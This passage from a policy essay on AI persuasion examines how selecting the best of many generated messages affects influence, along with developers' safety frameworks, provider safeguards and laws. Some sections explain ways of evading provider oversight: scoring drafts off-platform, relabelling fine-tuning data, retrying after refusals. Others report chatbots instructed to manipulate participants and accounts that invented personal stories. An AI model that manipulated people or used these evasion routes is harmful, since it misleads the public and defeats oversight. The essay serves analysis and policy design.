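Tadepalli goes further and argues that the experimental results do not carry over to the real world. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is an even smaller share than Vector Political's figures imply.

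Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But polls and election results are too crude to rule out a small effect. Campaigns also did not necessarily choose these advertisements for their persuasive effect.

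Linch weighs the experiments against the lack of visible effects and puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasion, broadly defined to include attracting attention and building relationships. This is only a judgement, and it gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, but that is reasonable because the experiments test a narrow skill under conditions that suit AI very well.

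### Selecting for attention

A sender who struggles to get attention can select the messages that attract the most of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that online content varies far more in how many people it reaches than in how much it persuades each of them. Selection has a larger effect when the options vary more, so selecting for reach could increase a sender's influence more than selecting for better arguments.

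If messages have an average effect of 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5, picking the best of 20 with a scorer whose correlation with the true effect is ρ = 0.5 raises the persuasive effect by 47%. Selecting for audience size could make a larger difference. Suppose the number of people who notice each post follows a log-normal distribution in which each standard deviation multiplies the audience by 2.7. Picking the best of 20 with a scorer that correlates equally well with the logarithm of the audience would then give a post that reaches about 2.3 times as many people as the average one.

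Reach is also easier to measure, because counting replies doesn't require a survey. A campaign that gets replies from 1.7% of voters could write 20 opening texts and send each to 5,000 people. If the true reply rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, this test has ρ = 0.94, and the winning text should get replies from about 2.6% of people, about 50% more than before. But if 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for a long conversation, the campaign still has long conversations with at most about one voter in 200.

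A post that attracts attention may do little to change minds. If reach and persuasive effect are unrelated, the post that reaches the most people will, on average, be no more persuasive than the others, although its larger audience still makes it worth sending. If a post spreads because it insults the other side, it may reach mostly people who already agree and annoy the rest. The sender could reduce this problem by choosing posts based on audience size multiplied by persuasive effect, but would have to measure both.

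Attention is also limited in a way that opinion change is not, because people have only so much time to read. When every sender selects for striking openings, much of the attention one sender gains comes from other senders. Openings that work at first may also soon look like all the others.

### Effects that fade

Only a small part of the persuasive effect of AI conversations lasts for months. The researchers who compared AI with human experts contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect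 on a new decision to donate.

A sender could select the messages whose effects last longest, but the test would be slow and expensive. If the differences between messages shrink as much as the average effect did, a sender would need nearly 50 times as many participants to rank the messages as accurately after several months as at first. Many participants would not return for the second survey.

Timing a message well is much easier than making its effect last. An effect that fades within weeks can still change a vote if the message arrives the day before an election, or prompt a donation if a payment button immediately follows it. Fading offers more protection against attempts to change what a society believes over many years.

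Repeating a message is another way to make up for its fading effect. Schroeder and colleagues worry that a swarm could stay in a community for years and gradually change its norms. Kalla's experiment is some evidence against this, since the chatbot barely persuaded people over eight weeks. But those people talked to one chatbot in private, while a swarm would try to convince people that many of their peers agree with its message, which may influence them differently.

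### Rival campaigns

Campaigns usually face opposition. If two opposing campaigns of equal size each select a message with an effect of 1.65 points instead of 1, and their effects cancel, the balance of opinion does not change. Selection changes the result when only one side uses it, or when one side has a larger audience or a better way of scoring messages.

A sender can prepare for opposition by testing each candidate message together with a rival's likely reply. The test would remove messages that work well alone but lose their effect after a rebuttal. It may also favour accurate messages, because false claims are easier to rebut. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, correcting people promptly left their belief lower than it had been at the start.

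Opposing campaigns may not be evenly matched. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, because social media rewards outrage and honest groups will not deceive or impersonate people. Two campaigns that cancel each other out can still do harm. If both choose the most persuasive messages and ignore accuracy, people could end up supporting the same policies as before while believing more false things about them.

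### Beneficial uses

A health charity can use the same method as a tobacco company, and the method could make many helpful messages more effective. Suppose a health service texts a million smokers, and testing raises the share who quit from 2.0% to 2.1%. For the price of a test, 1,000 more people would stop smoking. A health service can also get people's attention more easily than a political campaign can, because it can reach them when they book an appointment or ask for help.

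The measured outcome can also be a real action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* asked some of its 14,779 British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, and offered some the chance to donate. A charity could score its messages by such actions instead of by what people say they think.

AI conversations have also corrected false beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. The AI checked each person's claim and tailored its answer either to the information in the claim or to the person's values. Both methods reduced confidence in the claims, especially among the strongest believers. The two methods did not differ significantly, so selecting the better one would have gained little.

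*Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of such conversations matter. When the AI was not told to persuade but could still offer facts and counterarguments, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than with the standard method. It fell by 9.1 points when people knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, and by 13.8 points when the AI made about a third fewer factual claims. Only a version that could not use evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse. An honest sender may therefore be able to disclose its purpose, keep the facts and still persuade people, so it would gain less from searching for cleverer wording.

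A scorer that predicts which messages encourage vaccination could also help someone find messages that discourage it, the kind of misuse that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested. But a health service's own candidates would be of limited use for this. If their average effect is 1 point, with a spread of 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, the lowest-scoring of 20 would still be expected to raise vaccination intentions by 0.35 points. An opponent would have to write new candidates, and the scorer might not work on messages unlike those it learned from.

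## What AI developers have done and could do

Most people who use a language model for persuasion get it from a company, which can set rules for it, test it and monitor how people use it. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has one. The frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list the ability to help with biological weapons, but they treat persuasion differently.

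### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks it would track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The highest danger level, as quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* by the blogger thezvi, was a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks an ability under the framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions from society as a whole. It also left persuasion off a second list,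 of abilities that need more research before it can track them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with the problem and that persuasion was hard to test before release. The blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility of its own.

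The experiments on people partly support OpenAI's position. A message usually moves opinion by a few points, most of the effect fades within months, and a prompt correction can reverse it. But the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to undo excludes slow harms almost by definition. If a popular chatbot shifted the views of 100 million people by one point a year, the harm would not be immediate, and OpenAI could always argue that somebody might still undo it.

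The objection that persuasion is hard to test is weaker, because the UK chatbot experiments measured it in 19 models and OpenAI used to have contractors rate its models' arguments. But such tests are slower and more expensive than an automated quiz, and OpenAI wants tests that can keep up with more frequent releases.

OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Monitoring can catch people who misuse the current model, but it gives no warning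 that the next one will be much more persuasive.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company recommends only moderate security for such a model, on the grounds that the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for no longer tracking persuasion.

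Because the threshold refers to interactions with the model, a chatbot that sends the best of 12 replies could reach it. The charity's email and the tobacco company's article probably could not, since their readers never interact with the model.

The threshold is also vague, because Google DeepMind has not said whether a "substantial" change of belief means 3 points or 30. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises thresholds that rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. It graded developers on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all of them scored below 25%.

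The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. Harmful manipulation was not among the risks it listed when Anthropic announced it in December 2025, but by July 2026 Anthropic had added it, with tiers for evaluating models. One likely reason is the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to always assess harmful manipulation, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. So OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in the frameworks they wrote for regulators but not in their voluntary ones.

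### What the published tests score

A persuasion test can score a model's ordinary answers, its answers to the most effective prompt, or the best of many answers. In 2024, Anthropic had its models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, using four different prompts. Anthropic averaged the results across all four prompts and found that Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as human writers. The most persuasive prompt overall allowed the model to make up facts and sources, so someone willing to lie could have done better than that average by using only that prompt.

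Choosing the best argument might have added more, but this experiment could not measure how much. Only three people rated each argument, so luck would have strongly affected which one got the highest rating. Anthropic also tried using language models as scorers, and their scores did not correlate well with people's.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies, by Akbulut and colleagues, of manipulation in conversation. Some participants talked to a chatbot explicitly instructed to manipulate them, some to a chatbot without those instructions, and some to no chatbot. The topics included simulated investments and dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the chatbots were least effective at manipulation on health topics. A scorer that works for investments may therefore not work for supplements. King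 does not mention selecting the most effective of several replies, so the results are averages for particular prompts. Google DeepMind builds on these studies when it tests new models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic now tests whether models can run whole influence campaigns, and introduced the test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary, *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model runs a campaign on simulated social media platforms, where it has to deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a campaign to suppress voting. The tested version has had less safety training than the public one, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do rather than what it will agree to do.

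Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. With safeguards, the company's latest models refused nearly all of them. A later model, Mythos 5.1, scored in the Tier 2 range for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning it was so easy that it could not tell strong models apart. OpenAI describes a stricter approach to some other risks, in which it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

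An AI agent running a campaign could draft several posts and keep the ones that do well, so this test may include some selection. But the score covers the whole campaign, so it is impossible to tell how much selection added. Unlike the UK experiments, none of these company tests measured the effect on people of the best of many answers.

### How to test a model with selection

The developers' rules for testing other abilities are a good argument for including selection in tests of persuasion. OpenAI tries to bring out a model's full ability when testing it, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. Google DeepMind tries to give a model suitable software and extra computing power, and generating 64 answers instead of one is a simple way to use that power. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that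 evaluates AI models, also requires state-of-the-art methods that avoid underestimating a model's abilities.

A test with selection could work like this:

1. The evaluator picks 20 policy issues and decides in advance on the prompt, the scorer and the numbers of candidates to compare, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64.
2. The model writes 64 messages on each issue. The scorer picks the best of 4, the best of 16 and the best of all 64.
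3. New participants, who played no part in the scoring, each read a random candidate, one of the winners or an unrelated text.
4. The evaluator plots the persuasive effect against the number of candidates and checks how many false claims the messages contain at each point.

The evaluator has to fix the number of candidate messages before the test. Otherwise, a company that wanted a reassuring result could report whichever number gave the smallest effect. The evaluator also has to name the exact scorer, because the result applies only to that combination of model and scorer. Ideally, the evaluator would test several scorers that a sender might use, such as the model itself, a free open-weight model and a small survey.

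Measuring the effect on new participants avoids the winner's curse, but the result of a search also varies by chance from issue to issue. With a spread of 0.5 points and ρ = 0.7, the true effect of the message selected as best from 16 has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on a single issue, so one search could look much better or worse than usual. Averaging over 20 issues reduces the standard deviation to about 0.09 points.

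If the average message has an effect of 1 point, messages picked by the same scorer from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates should have effects of 1.00, 1.36, 1.62 and 1.82 points. If the effect stays flat as the number of candidates grows, that would mean that the messages are about equally persuasive or that the scorer cannot distinguish them. If the effect rises and then falls, that would mean that the search has started to select messages the scorer overrates. The evaluator should not extrapolate to thousands of candidates, because a sample of 64 messages provides very little information about the rarest ones.

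If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for starting opinions, as in the UK experiments, the test needs about 9,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain from 16 candidates. Five groups at $2.50 per person would cost about $115,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. With a poor scorer (ρ = 0.3), the gain would be so small that each group would need about 50,000 people. A company might reasonably stop before recruiting that many and conclude that this scorer adds little.

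The evaluator should keep the messages and their measured effects private, since other people could use them to train a scorer. The curve would be fairly safe to publish.

### What a provider can see

A provider that runs a model on its own servers sees what users ask and what the model answers. It usually doesn't see which answer a user publishes or how readers react, although a user searching for the most effective message relies on both steps.

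#### Usage rules

Anthropic banned all political campaigning and lobbying with its models in 2024. By April 2026, its rules targeted deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting, and in its tests it treated writing campaign material as a legitimate request. The newer approach allows honest campaigns to use Claude, but it requires Anthropic to tell them from deceptive ones. OpenAI's 2025 restriction on campaigning is simpler, but enforcing it still requires knowing what a user is doing.

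Anthropic tests whether its models follow its rules by giving them 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election-related requests. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations about influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. A user can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of succeeding, a user who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 71% of the time. In practice, the same requests probably fail repeatedly, and a user who keeps trying is easier to notice.

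A sender who wants hundreds of drafts is also likely to use the API, which connects software to the model, instead of the chat website. Anthropic found that safety instructions on its website made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without them. But the tobacco company in the earlier example doesn't need to get past a refusal, since it asks only for accurate articles.

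#### Bulk requests for variants

A provider can detect an account that repeatedly requests the same message. Advertisers, charities and researchers do this too, so most alarms would be false. If one in 1,000 accounts making such requests belonged to a covert operation, and a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to covert operations.

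Limiting the number of drafts each account can generate would not help much. Cutting the number from 100 to 20 reduces the gain from picking the best one by only about a quarter, and a sender could get the other 80 by opening more accounts.

Selection in a chatbot is easier to recognise. A system that generates 12 replies to every message sends the provider the same conversation 12 times. The provider can also see which reply the system chose, because the next request includes it. But customer service companies may use the same method to choose the most helpful reply, and the provider can't tell from the pattern alone how the replies are scored.

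#### Limits on fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. A provider can inspect the training file and reject it if it pairs messages with changes of opinion. The UK researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to make their scorer, and the Zurich researchers fine-tuned it on comments that had changed people's minds. OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights, so both teams must have used a service where this check was possible.

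The check would also have blocked useful research unless the provider made exceptions. A less scrupulous customer could get past it by relabelling the opinion scores as customer satisfaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company in Fortune (2025) for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI's framework does call for another review if there is reason to think that fine-tuning has made a model much more capable. But this applies only to the abilities OpenAI tracks, so it would not cover a model that had only become more persuasive.

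#### Refusing to score deceptive messages

A model could refuse to rank messages that contain invented facts. This would restrict scoring, which matters more than the number of drafts. It would also hinder a health agency that wants to rank vaccine rumours to decide which to answer first. A provider could exempt health agencies, but it would have to verify their identity.

A hosted model's refusal may not hinder a dishonest sender much. When Labruna and colleagues had models pick the winning argument from the text alone, a small open-weight model did no worse than OpenAI's o3, so the sender could have used the small model instead.

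#### Accuracy requirements

A provider can instruct its models to make only accurate claims, and can check their answers against other sources before sending them. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that honest senders with good evidence would lose little persuasive power.

Automated checks work best on public facts. They would have had trouble with the personal histories that the Zurich accounts invented, because there is no source against which to check an anonymous user's experiences. Strictly requiring text to pass such checks would also interfere with fiction, satire and debate practice. And a user can still add a false statistic after the model has finished.

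#### Looking for manipulative methods

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that developers examine how a model persuades people, through mechanisms such as building trust, personalising messages and deceiving people. They suggested prompting a model to classify manipulative text and having testers try to elicit such text. A provider can check a single answer this way without knowing who will read it or whether it will persuade them.

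But in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of manipulative tactics in a message did not reliably predict how persuasive it was. King adds that certain tactics may be more likely to cause harm, but that this needs more research. A classifier that detects these tactics can therefore protect people from being deceived or pressured, but it can't reliably pick out the most effective of 20 drafts, and it would pass all 20 of the tobacco company's articles.

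#### Investigating accounts

Investigators can examine everything an account has done and its links to other accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing is especially useful against selection because the AI provider has the drafts and the social media platform has the published post, so together they could work out which draft a sender chose. But this takes time, and a campaign may have ended before anyone matches the drafts to the post.

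### Open-weight models and outside scorers

Developers can't monitor how people use a model once they have released its weights, because users can run it on their own computers. Users can also remove its safety training. Even with a hosted model, a sender can request 20 drafts and then score them elsewhere, with an open-weight model or a survey, so that the provider sees only 20 ordinary requests.

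Developers of open-weight models have their best chance to limit misuse before release. They should test each model at that stage with both fine-tuning and selection, because users will be able to do both. OpenAI's framework already suggests fine-tuning a model during testing if the company plans to release the weights, but only for the risks the framework tracks.

Even a bad result might not stop a release. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks. It also considers what other public models can do, since one more persuasive model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer follows it, each release makes the next easier to justify.

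Anyone can now generate persuasive text, but developers have more control over good scorers, the models that predict which messages will be most persuasive. Building a good scorer requires data on how people responded to many messages, and few organisations have much of it. AI companies could keep such data and the reward models trained on it private, and limit which employees can use them. This could reduce misuse more than capping the number of drafts would.

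Keeping scorers secret would also hurt honest senders. A small charity that cannot afford a survey would benefit more from a good public scorer than a rich campaign that can pay for its own tests. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check which messages the companies' scorers rate highly.

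## What laws and platforms require

When a sender scores drafts on its own computers, an AI developer can't see the scoring, but the law still applies. Most of the relevant rules cover only the message people receive, and far fewer cover the drafts or how the sender chose between them.

### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold at once:

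1. Somebody puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

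Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intends to manipulate. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training rewards them. The same reasoning should apply to a sender who picks the top-scoring message without knowing why it works.

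The tobacco company in the earlier example publishes whichever of 20 accurate articles leaves smokers least inclined to quit. A 2003 EU directive bans most tobacco advertising online and in the press, and it might cover this article however the company produced it. But the directive applies only to tobacco, and a betting firm could use the same method on customers who are thinking of closing their accounts, so it matters what the AI Act adds.

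The company meets the first condition by using a language model. It could argue that the AI did only the harmless part, since the company used a survey to choose the articles, but this argument would be weaker if a second model had scored them.

The second condition is the main obstacle for a regulator, because every fact in the article is true. But the Commission's definition of deceptive techniques includes misleading information. Its guidelines draw on consumer law, under which the EU's Court of Justice has found that accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented. An article that describes one failed attempt after another but never mentions how many people succeed might count as misleading. The company would reply that testing which text works best is normal marketing. The Commission accepts that advertising is not manipulative in itself, and it wants regulators to interpret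 the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

The third condition requires a substantial effect on people's decisions. Regulators normally have to consider the average member of the targeted group. In the earlier example, that person hardly changes, since the chosen article lowered intention to quit by about 0.65 points on average. But the same average could come from a few smokers who gave up on quitting altogether, and the guidelines allow regulators to examine individual cases when the average is a poor guide.

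The harm is easier to establish, because smoking for longer can cause serious and lasting illness. The guidelines also describe the opposite case, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which the Commission considers lawful because it is unlikely to do significant harm. A health service could therefore use a more manipulative technique than the tobacco company and still comply.

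Selecting aggressively among fair and accurate articles probably does not break the ban. The company is at more risk if the article it chooses is misleading, and its own survey could then be used against it. A regulator has to show a plausible link between the technique, the decision and the harm, and the company measured much of that link in its survey before publishing. The company therefore has a reason to measure something less incriminating, such as how long people spend reading.

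A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under this ban, a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. It would be easier to apply than the general ban if the company tested its articles on people in extreme poverty and kept the one that worked best on them. The ban doesn't cover every vulnerability, and the Commission specifically excludes loneliness.

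Neither ban fits political persuasion well. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a voter who changes sides after reading a misleading appeal has not obviously suffered any of them. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, has criticised the guidelines for lacking concrete examples about elections.

### AI systems meant to influence elections

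The AI Act deals with elections mainly through its rules on high-risk systems, which must pass a risk assessment before they go on sale. These rules cover AI that is intended to influence how people vote and whose output reaches people directly. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

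The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which AI systems count as high-risk. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft includes chatbots built to win support for a candidate or policy and AI that targets political advertisements, but excludes tools that generate campaign material. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

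Under the draft, a campaign chatbot that sends the best of 12 replies would be high-risk. A tool that writes 20 emails and ranks them for campaign staff probably would not be, although voters read the winning email too. The likely reason is that a person decides whether to send the email, but this adds little protection if that person always sends whatever the tool ranks first.

The European Partnership for Democracy wants the final guidelines to cover systems that analyse voter data when their results feed directly into messages to voters. The same principle would cover systems that score messages, and would apply to message selection more directly than anything in the current draft. It could also cover a lot of routine software, such as mailing tools that use AI to pick a subject line.

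### Labels for AI-generated text

The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. They require developers to mark AI output, including text, in a format that software can detect. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, writes that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.

Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest also has to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exception would probably apply if a charity employee reads and approves the winning appeal. Neither the mark nor the label shows how many versions the sender generated or why the sender chose this one.

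Labels also seem to do little to make messages less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Each person saw a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

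In the earlier experiments on sponsored books and conspiracy theories, too, AI still persuaded people after a warning. People may judge a message mostly by its arguments, which a label doesn't change. These labels disclosed who wrote the message or what it was for, and people might react differently to a notice that the message had scored highest of 1,000 in a test of persuasiveness.

### Duties of model developers

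The AI Act has further rules for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply with them. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter concerns only a small number of developers.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers. Companies that sign it must develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. One obvious scenario is a sender who generates thousands of messages and keeps the most effective. The code also asks companies to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, for example by giving it more computing power while it answers, which could include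 best-of-n selection.

The code is one of the few instruments that could address selection before anybody sends a message. But it does not specifically require tests that include selection, and companies have much freedom to choose their scenarios. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, so the practice is still developing.

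### EU rules on political advertising

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so the charity's appeal for a smoking ban could be a political advertisement. The definition also includes preparing a message, which could cover generating drafts and choosing between them.

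The duties are narrower than this definition. For seven years, companies that sell political advertising services must keep records of the advertisement, the service they provided, the price and the sponsor. Publishers must label each advertisement and provide a notice that includes who paid for it, how much it cost and, where feasible, how many views and reactions it got. Neither list includes rejected drafts or test results. The notice has to mention an earlier version only if the publisher withdrew it for breaking the regulation. If the charity writes and sends its own email, nobody is selling an advertising service, so most of these duties seem not to apply.

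How much the records reveal depends on how a campaign chooses its message.

| How the campaign chooses | What the required records show |
|---|---|
| A language model scores the drafts | The winning advertisement only |
| A company tests the drafts on a survey panel | The winner, and that the campaign paid for testing |
| The campaign runs several versions online and compares them | Every version, with its views and reactions where feasible |
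| A platform uses personal data to decide who sees which version | Also the groups targeted, the kinds of data used and the role of AI |

A researcher could therefore partly reconstruct a live test. If nine versions of an advertisement stop running after a few thousand views and the tenth reaches a million people, the tenth probably won. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the campaign had compared donations, clicks or something else. Surveys, which are better at measuring changes of opinion, leave much less evidence.

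The strictest rules apply to personal data. An online campaign can use it to target people or increase an advertisement's reach only if the campaign itself collected the data from those people and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or health, is banned even with consent. Newsletters that charities and parties send to their own subscribers are exempt, but only if the senders do not use personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive".

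Under this wording, the charity can send the best of 20 appeals to its whole list under the exemption, but if it uses subscribers' ages to decide which of the 20 each person gets, it loses the exemption and needs their consent. A bandit algorithm that only counts total clicks for each version is harder to classify because it processes people's clicks but does not use them to treat anyone differently.

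The EU controls personalisation more tightly than selection, although selection added more to persuasion in the UK chatbot experiments. The consent rules still make sense as privacy protection, but they leave selection mostly unrestricted.

### What platforms have to do, and their own rules

Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, and both blamed the new regulation. Campaigns can still publish ordinary posts and email their supporters, but there is usually no public archive of other versions of these messages. The regulation may therefore have reduced how much testing researchers can see.

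The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks from their advertising systems and recommendation algorithms, according to the European Commission. These include the risk that people deliberately manipulate the service. The duties cover message selection when the platform does it, but not when a sender selects a message elsewhere and then posts it. Meta's delivery system, for example, shows the best-performing version of an advertiser's ad to more people, and Meta has to consider how this affects public debate.

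Platforms' own rules also focus on what people publish and on the accounts they use. Meta removes networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, whatever the posts are about. This can stop a covert operation from testing messages, but Meta allows the same tests from accounts that don't hide who runs them. Since 2024, Meta has also required advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or altered images, video and audio in political ads when these depict events that never happened or people saying things they never said. The rule doesn't require them to disclose AI-written text.

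Outside the EU, Meta's public Ad Library lists political advertisements with ranges for their cost and views. Like the European records, it can reveal tests run through published ads but not tests run privately.

### The United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political persuasion from government control, and it may also protect how speakers prepare their messages. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their marketing to individual doctors. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A limit on testing political messages would probably face a similar objection, especially since political speech has stronger protection than marketing.

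More than 20 states have passed laws on AI in election material. Most cover realistic fake images, video or audio of candidates, and either require a disclaimer or ban the fakes shortly before an election. They generally don't cover written appeals, and they don't regulate how a campaign chooses between versions of a message. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it restricted free speech and the other because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post.

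California also passed a law in 2018 against bots that hide their identity to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way. A campaign can comply by disclosing that its texts come from a bot, and the law does not limit how it then selects replies. The law would not have covered most of the comments in the Zurich experiment even if the readers had been in California, because the accounts were arguing about general opinions, not trying to influence purchases or votes.

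Federal rules cover only parts of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but it has no general power over political messages. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices need the same prior consent as other robocalls, which limits how senders can deliver a message but not how they choose it.

### China

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, explicitly cover algorithms that generate content and algorithms that rank and select it. Providers must regularly review how their algorithms work and what effects they have, and must not design algorithms that get users addicted or lead them to spend excessively. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities and submit a self-assessment.

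These rules come closer to covering selection than most Western ones. A chatbot company that chose replies for their persuasive effect would probably have to register the system that scores them. But the rules apply to services that provide information to users, so a company that privately ranked 20 drafts and posted one by hand would probably fall outside them. They also require providers to promote values the government favours, so the authorities can use the rules to control which opinions spread as well as to protect people from manipulation.

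### Rules aimed at selection itself

Lawmakers could require senders to disclose how many versions they tested and what they measured. The EU might not need a new law to do this for political advertising, because the European Commission can already add items to the transparency notice. The Commission would have to show that the addition helps people understand an advertisement's context and aims.

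When a disclosure gives both the number of versions and the measure used to choose among them, the measure is more useful to readers. The quality of the scorer usually matters more than the number of versions, and the number is easy to manipulate. If a language model cuts 100 drafts to ten and a charity tests those ten on people, the charity could report either figure. The measure is harder to misrepresent without lying. If a company discloses that it chose an article because it made smokers less likely to quit, readers learn what the company wanted.

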